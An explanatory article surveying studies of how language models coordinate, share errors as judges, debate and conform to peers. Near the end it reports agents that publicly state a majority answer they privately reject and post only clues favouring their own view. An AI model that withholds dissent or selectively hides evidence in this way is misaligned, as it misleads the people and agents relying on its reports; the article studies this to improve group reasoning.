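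Some of the questions show what the models missed. In one, players choose between winning champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy. People who had to match mostly chose money and scored 4.33. The models scored 2.80 when they chose freely, 2.71 when they tried to match and 1.89 when they tried to guess. In another, the choices are the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People who had to guess another person's answer mostly chose 2000, whereas many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime.

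When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people who had to match favoured Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, often reasoning that another language model would do the same. This would work if both saw the options in the same order, but the order was random.

More reasoning didn't help. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway. Ballestero and colleagues likewise found that models trained to reason step by step were no better than others at making the same choice, although they were better at making different choices.

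Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players each decide who should get each of several disks on a board. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if not, both lose a fifth of it. Two people together earned about 51 points on average. With a GPT-oss model in place of one of them, the total was 61, and with a simple rule that gives each disk to the nearer player, it was 66. A model could do this well just by habitually dividing things by distance, and the game has no free-choice version that would reveal such a habit.

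### Does it matter who the partner is?

If models reason about their partners, describing the partner differently should change their choices. Ballestero and colleagues repeated their experiment with prompts that described the other player as either an identical copy of the model or "another person". With a copy, agreement rose by 1.7 points when the game rewarded matching and fell by 2.0 points when it rewarded differing. With a person, agreement rose by 0.9 and 1.2 points respectively. None of these average changes is statistically distinguishable from zero, although the models mentioned the described partner in their written reasoning.

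For matching, this isn't strong evidence against reasoning about the partner, because a famous city is a sensible choice whether the partner is a person or a copy. But knowing that the partner is a copy should be useful when the task is to differ, since a copy is the hardest partner to differ from. Models without step-by-step reasoning became significantly better at differing when they learned that they faced a copy. The reasoning models, which were better at differing to begin with, gained less.

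Aharon and colleagues tried a prompt that placed the model in Amsterdam or Nottingham, paired it with a person from there and told it to choose what people from that city would like. The Qwen models' score for matching on the Amsterdam questions rose from 1.92 to 2.80, and the Llama models' from 2.24 to 2.59. The prompt changed both the partner and the instruction, so we can't tell which helped.

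These scores measure how well the models matched each other, even though the prompt described a human partner. Aharon and colleagues also tested how well one model, GPT-oss-120B, would match real people by mixing its answers with those of the human participants. On the matching questions, the mixed group scored 0.54 lower than the human-only group in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. The cultural prompt reduced these gaps to 0.09 and 0.49, so another person would still have been a better partner than the model.

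In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (August 2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues told every model they tested that the other players were running the same model. The models were Gemini 3.5 Flash (released in May 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna (July 2026) and 11 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model saw the payoffs of a one-round game with two to ten options and stated a probability for each option. Scores ranged from −1 for the lowest possible total payoff to 1 for the highest, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy.

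That baseline is easy to beat in a matching game. With ten equally good options, the worst such equilibrium is to choose at random, which matches a tenth of the time. Two copies of a model that both choose the same favourite option always match and score 1, but this is also a Nash equilibrium, so they haven't beaten equilibrium play in general.

The prisoner's dilemma is a harder test, because mutual defection is its only equilibrium. Most of the models scored between 0.2 and 0.65, so they cooperated at least part of the time. An embedded agent that is sure it faces a copy would cooperate too. But the models knew who their partner was in every version that Sinishaw and colleagues ran, so they may simply tend to cooperate with anyone.

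### Why similarity hurts when partners must differ

Suppose two copies of a language model must name different cities. One reasons that most players would say Paris, so it picks a more obscure city, Reykjavik. The other has read the same prompt and may pick Reykjavik for the same reason. Reasoning for longer doesn't help if both still reach the same city. Two copies that always give the same answer to the same prompt will fail every task that requires them to differ, though they will succeed whenever they only need to match.

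To differ, two agents need randomness or something that sets them apart. If each chose at random from 100 cities, they would differ 99% of the time. People differ in their memories and tastes, which is probably why their agreement fell to 4%. Two copies of the same model agreed 27% of the time, while two different models, which are less alike, agreed 9% of the time. In Ballestero and colleagues' data, pairs of models that agreed more in free choice also tended to agree more both when trying to match and when trying to differ, so the same similarity helped them match and kept them from differing.

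The models had enough answers to choose from. When Ballestero and colleagues told them to list 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time. That is more than a perfect lottery over such lists would usually give, but less than half the 27% rate without the instruction. So the models could carry out a method that made them much better at differing, but they didn't use it well enough without being told to.

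A user can also change the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At the lowest temperature, copies agreed significantly more in all three versions. At the highest, they agreed somewhat less, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and people were still better at differing. Giving each copy the age, occupation and other traits of a real participant made the results more like people's, but people were still much better at differing. Between different models, these descriptions made matching worse and didn't improve differing.

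In the games of Sinishaw and colleagues, several open-weight models did very badly when they had to differ. Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

That score is surprisingly high for two copies. Take the simplest such game, with two options and a payoff of 1 to each player if they differ. If both copies choose the first option with probability *p*, independently of each other, they differ with probability

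2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is never more than 1/2. Choosing at random already achieves this, and it scores 0. Copies that follow the same rule can therefore do no better than 0 on average, unless the rule refers to something that differs between them.

The experiment did provide such a difference, because one copy played as Player 1 and the other as Player 2. A rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option and Player 2 takes the second" would make their choices differ every time. GPT-5.6 Luna probably used a rule of this kind. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the weaker models' failures to the lack of a player number to break the tie, but those models played under the same numbering. Using the numbers still takes coordination, since both copies have to settle on the same way of assigning options to players.

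The open-weight models did worse in games between two teams of two or three agents each. With three options, nearly all of their scores were below 0. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two frontier models out of these games because of the cost, so we can't tell from these results whether stronger models would fail too.

### Sharing a limited resource

Agents' choices need to differ when they all want something that can't serve all of them. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) studies this with a game based on the economist W. Brian Arthur's El Farol problem, in which people enjoy a bar only when it isn't too crowded. Three or four models repeatedly decide whether to go to a bar with room for one or two of them. They see attendance in recent rounds, but don't know that the other players are also models. Most have a short personality description, such as optimistic or cautious.

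A model gains 1 point for going to the bar when it isn't overcrowded or staying at home when it is, and loses 1 point otherwise.

When four players each chose whether to go to a bar with room for two, a group of larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overcrowded it in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. Players who decided by coin toss would have overcrowded it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models may do worse because they reason alike and so make the same choice.

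But the models' instructions were to maximise their points, and the points don't reward them for keeping the bar uncrowded. A player who stays at home gains only when the others overcrowd it. Suppose each player goes with the same probability *p*. Going wins if at most one of the other three goes, and staying wins only if all three go. In equilibrium the two must be equally likely to win:

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*³.

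The solution is about 0.65, and the bar is then overcrowded in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models' 53.8% is close to what we would expect from independent players who all want points. In another equilibrium, three players always go and one always stays at home. The bar is then overcrowded in every round, but none of the three would gain by staying at home, because they would instead lose a point for missing a bar that wasn't overcrowded.

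The larger models' 72.5% is higher than the 57%, but Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in personalities and in the amount of randomness added to the choices. They report no margins of error for the comparison.

Other runs suggest that the personality descriptions matter a great deal. With three players and room for one, the bar was overcrowded in 89% of rounds when all three were optimists, 81% when they expected past patterns to continue, and 25% when they were cautious. At equilibrium, the figure is 50%. The optimists' high rate is unsurprising, since their prompt told them to expect that the bar wouldn't be too crowded, which gave them a reason to keep going to the bar.

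In these runs, the players' choices were nearly uncorrelated from round to round. Mori and Johnson's measure of diversity, which is 3 when three players' choices are uncorrelated, was between 2.88 and 2.98. A player who goes every time also counts as uncorrelated with the others under this measure. So the optimists overcrowded the bar mainly because each went too often, and less because they all chose the same nights. To test whether similarity is to blame, one would have to compare groups of copies with groups of different models under the same prompts.

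### Can we measure common knowledge between models?

None of these experiments directly measures what the models believe about each other. *Who Knows Who Knows?*, by Tianqi Song and colleagues, proposes a way to do so (in *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume of workshop papers; Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). In its task, several language model agents explore a small grid world, work out the colour of a key and must unlock a door at the same time. Unlike the models in the other experiments, these agents can communicate, by writing messages that everyone can read.

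Song and colleagues would count a fact as approximate common knowledge if three things happen within a short period:

- The agents agree about the fact and about what the others believe about it.
- They confirm this to each other in messages such as "I know that you know".
- Nobody changes their beliefs about the fact for at least three turns.

A planned experiment will compare agents that chat freely, agents whose prompt asks them to state their own beliefs, and agents whose prompt also asks what the others believe and whether they know that the others know. The researchers expect the last group to do best but have not yet reported any results.

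The measure has several weaknesses. The last prompt asks for the sentences that the measure counts, so a high score may only show that the agents follow instructions. The agents can also meet all three conditions if they all wrongly believe that the key is red, although a false belief can't be common knowledge. And the measure stops at beliefs about beliefs, while the two climbers in the email game could have many more levels of knowledge and still stay at home.

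Another problem is that the agents share all their messages. If they all know that everyone reads every message, a true message about the key's colour makes the colour common knowledge, as the father's announcement does for the muddy children, and nobody needs to confirm it. Agents that understood this might say nothing further and fail the test.

A better test would look at what the agents do. The experimenters could give every agent the same fact, either in the shared messages or privately, like the professor's announcement and whispers about Maine. They could also vary the penalty for trying the door alone, since a higher penalty requires an agent to be surer that the others will try it too. Agents that track what is public should try the door more often after a shared message than after private ones, especially when the penalty is high. If the agents act the same way in both cases, their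 saying "we all know" is not evidence of common knowledge.

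## Groups of language models that agree on wrong answers

Several language models can give the same answer, each knowing that the others give it, and still be wrong. How strongly their agreement supports the answer depends on how their mistakes are related.

Suppose five judges answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

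10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 ≈ 0.84.

If all five judges always give the same answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge. Now suppose they all give the same answer on half the questions and err independently on the rest.

| Five judges, each right 70% of the time | Majority is right | Unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always independent | 84% | 99% |
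| Same answer on half the questions | 77% | 74% |
| Always the same answer | 70% | 70% |

As judges share more of their answers, a unanimous answer loses value much faster than the majority loses accuracy. Five judges who share half their answers are often all wrong, which hardly ever happens with five independent judges.

A majority can even do worse than a single judge. Suppose all five are right on half the questions, while on the other half a random three of them fall for the same trick. Each judge is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right only 50% of the time. The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. It is about 0.29 here and 0.5 in the middle row of the table, so we can't predict how accurate a vote will be from the correlation alone.

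### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched 33% of the time. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random errors.

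Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. Pairs of accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after they accounted for company and architecture. They also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rate applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had picked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. With the models, around 20% got none, though some of these applicants may have been unsuitable.

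Later studies found the same problem in newer models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human answers counted as correct. The models' vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. A vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%.

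Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors. This is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much as the group's. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, it is about 2.2, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them.

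Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, repeated the measurement with models from this summer. The judges picked the better of two responses in 400 pairs from the RewardBench test and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, which is about safety.

| Judges | Error correlation (RewardBench) | Effective votes (RewardBench) | Majority right, RewardBench | Majority right, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
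| Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Those three, three Gemini models and the five small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The three frontier models come from different companies, yet their errors are more strongly correlated than those of the small models. Adding weaker judges may help because they make different mistakes. Doing so gave the best vote on PKU-SafeRLHF. On RewardBench, adding the five small models to the six frontier models raised the vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT, Claude and Grok did better on their own.

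More complex ways of counting votes have helped little. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy, and also tried an established method that estimates each judge's error rates. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the judges' results and what independent voting would achieve. Hossain and colleagues built filters that discount agreement between judges with similar errors. In 11 tests on factual claims and code, none of the filters qualified as an improvement over a simple majority vote.

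### When wrong answers scatter

Agreement is better evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different families, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, solve problems separately. Liu then used their agreement to choose among one model's 12 solutions to each problem. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, this method chose a correct solution 17 times, while the most common answer among the 12 solutions was correct 11 times.

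AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999, so models that make separate mistakes seldom give the same wrong answer. The four models never all agreed on a wrong answer to these problems, but they did on 14.3% of questions in a ten-option multiple-choice test. The subject matters less than Liu's contrast between mathematics and science suggests, because the rate was 4.0% on olympiad mathematics and 3.0% on graduate-level science. The models' scores were also strangely low. By voting, they answered 37% of the science questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, so something in the set-up may have lowered their scores.

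*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests models on questions with tempting wrong options. It reports that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

### Shared training or wrong labels?

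These models answered separately, so none of them was giving in to the others. An obvious possible cause is their training data, since many models learn from much of the same text. But Kim and colleagues didn't test this directly, and newer studies haven't settled it. Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the gap. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models further training by reinforcement learning, and their error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This training was brief, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of the training companies give frontier models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a cheaper kind of judge, but its data couldn't separate the possible causes.

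Errors in the answer key are another possible cause. If a label is wrong, every judge that gets the question right appears to make the same mistake. Suppose three judges each agree with the labels 92% of the time, 4% of the labels are wrong, and the judges otherwise err independently. The correlation between their errors would be about 0.43, compared with 0.56 in the table. The correlation would be about 0.1 between one of these judges and a judge that agrees with the labels only 66% of the time. Hossain and colleagues measured 0.07 between frontier and small models.

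Reversing up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation between small judges. But those judges disagree with more than a third of the labels, so wrong labels account for few of their apparent errors. Wrong labels could account for a larger share when judges are right more than nine times out of ten, and to check this, someone would have to recheck the questions those judges all got wrong.

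### Debate and a plain vote

If models could correct each other's mistakes by talking, discussion should do better than a vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested this with five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, from arithmetic to medicine. Each copy answered, read other copies' full responses and revised its own, for two, three or five rounds. The baseline was a majority vote on the first answers.

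| Average accuracy | One copy | Vote without debate | Best of nine forms of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Debate beat a single copy but not the vote. Much of the gap for Qwen comes from arithmetic, where the vote was right on 99% of questions and the form of debate that did best overall was right on 76%. Without arithmetic, that form of debate averages 73.4% and the vote averages 73.2%. For Llama, the vote stays ahead even without arithmetic. Most of the sets had only 100 to 300 questions, so small differences may be due to chance.

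Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of how beliefs move during debate. Picture each agent's belief as an urn of balls, one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. It then adds one ball for every answer it has seen, including its own. (Formally, the balls are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and adding them is a Bayesian update.)

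Suppose each of five agents starts with seven balls for the right answer and three for the wrong one. On average, 3.5 of their five answers are right. If each agent then adds one ball for each answer, it has an average of 10.5 right balls out of 15, which is still 70%. In a particular debate the share might rise to 80% or fall below 50%, but its expected value doesn't change. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

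After one round of debate, the agents are as accurate on average as before, but their errors are less independent because all five have added the same balls. In this example, a vote is right 83.7% of the time before the debate and 82.6% of the time after one round.

In the experiments, too, the average accuracy of the five copies stayed roughly flat from round to round. But unlike the agents in the theory, which only count answers, the copies read each other's reasoning, so their accuracy should have risen if they could reliably tell a good argument from a bad one.

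Choi and colleagues also tried to improve the debate. When copies kept any answer that matched the previous majority, or adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time, Qwen's average rose to about 76%, which beat ordinary debate but not the vote. Keeping every correct answer fixed raised the average to about 83%, but this requires knowing which answers are correct.

Other studies mostly find that debate adds little, though results vary with the model and the task. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debate lowered the accuracy of every group of small models it tested on common-sense questions. On the same benchmark, Choi and colleagues found that debate made Llama less accurate but raised Qwen's accuracy from 83.0% to 85.7%. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with having each model recheck only its own work. On hard school mathematics, copies of Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.3%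 after debating and 41.0% after rechecking alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

### When debate does better

Debate can beat a vote only if some agent proposes the right answer while the majority prefers a wrong one. *When Debate Helps* (2026) calls these cases recoverable headroom, and they made up 14% of the questions on the Colombian law test. The agents must also be able to recognise the right answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat voting when agents use each other's responses as evidence about a concept underlying the question.

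In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o had to infer product attributes that weren't stated outright. With ten model calls each, two agents debating for five rounds scored 87.9%, a majority vote 86.7% and a single answer 85.7%. With three to five agents and only two rounds, debate scored 85.2% to 86.8%, so the small advantage disappeared.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) tested two remedies, which were starting from a more varied set of answers and having agents state how confident they are. Combining the two beat both ordinary debate and a majority vote on six reasoning benchmarks. The urns show why stated confidence could help. If agents with the right answer are more confident, and each of their answers adds two balls instead of one, the average share of right balls rises from 70% to about 75% in one round. The share falls if the agents with wrong answers are more confident.

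### Giving in to the majority

Agents may also drop a correct answer just because the others disagree. Experimenters measure this separately from shared mistakes by scripting the other agents' answers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models on questions they had first answered correctly. When all their peers gave a wrong answer, the models switched to a wrong answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of questions that asked them to recall a fact in their own words.

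People conform much less if even one other person breaks with the majority. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested for the same effect in language models, using seven peers. Models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed 7.1% of the time without an ally and 6.0% with one. For models with up to 4 billion parameters, the rate rose from 27.8% to 29.2% with one ally, and it fell steeply only as allies approached a majority.

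However, size doesn't fully explain how often models give in. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 gave in 8% of the time, compared with 39% for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 and 90% for a Llama model. The study also found traces of the original premise inside some models that had given in, though these were faint in the Llama model.

A model is sometimes right to give in to its peers. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. A remedy that makes a model keep its answers also makes it keep the wrong ones. The title of *Conformity Mitigations* refers to this trade-off between resisting wrong peers and learning from correct ones.

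### Clues that nobody mentions

Even agents that reason well can agree on the wrong answer if they exchange opinions without the evidence behind them. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks. Suppose three agents must choose between two flats. All three know the same two advantages of the first flat, and each knows a different advantage of the second. Each agent prefers the first flat because it knows of two advantages for that flat and only one for the other, but together they know of three advantages of the second. A vote can't correct this false consensus because all three would vote for the first flat. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts such tasks for language models, using ones that a single agent can solve when it has all the facts.

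Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, work out when discussion can overturn a wrong majority. Their model uses three rates:

- *c*, how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway
- *a*, how often such an agent then adopts that answer privately as well
- *γ*, how often visible dissent corrects an agent, minus how often it misleads one

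If nearly everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the small group of correct agents by about

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The group grows only if *c*, the share of the time that agents hide their dissent, is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). With *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.6, for example, the threshold is about 0.55. The group then grows by 16% a round if agents hide their dissent 40% of the time and shrinks by 17% if they hide it 70% of the time.

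Mansuri and colleagues tested this with nine language models on hidden-profile tasks. In each round, an agent could post a recommendation and at most one clue. The experimenters also asked the agent for its answer in a separate query and said that nobody else would see the answer. As the model predicts, the more dissent agents withheld, the less discussion improved on the initial vote. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and increased the gain, while telling them to value cohesion did the opposite.

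When the experimenters forced agents to hide all dissent, the gain nearly vanished, which suggests that withholding dissent was a cause. Forcing agents to reveal all dissent helped only GPT-4o mini. The other three models in this test, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public as in private, so they had no dissent to reveal.

Models that reason before answering withheld less, but they more often adopted the majority's answer in private too. Switching reasoning off made them better at correcting a wrong majority. The models also tended to post clues that supported their own answer and withhold the rest. Telling a model to give its honest opinion doesn't fix this, because the others still need the missing clues.
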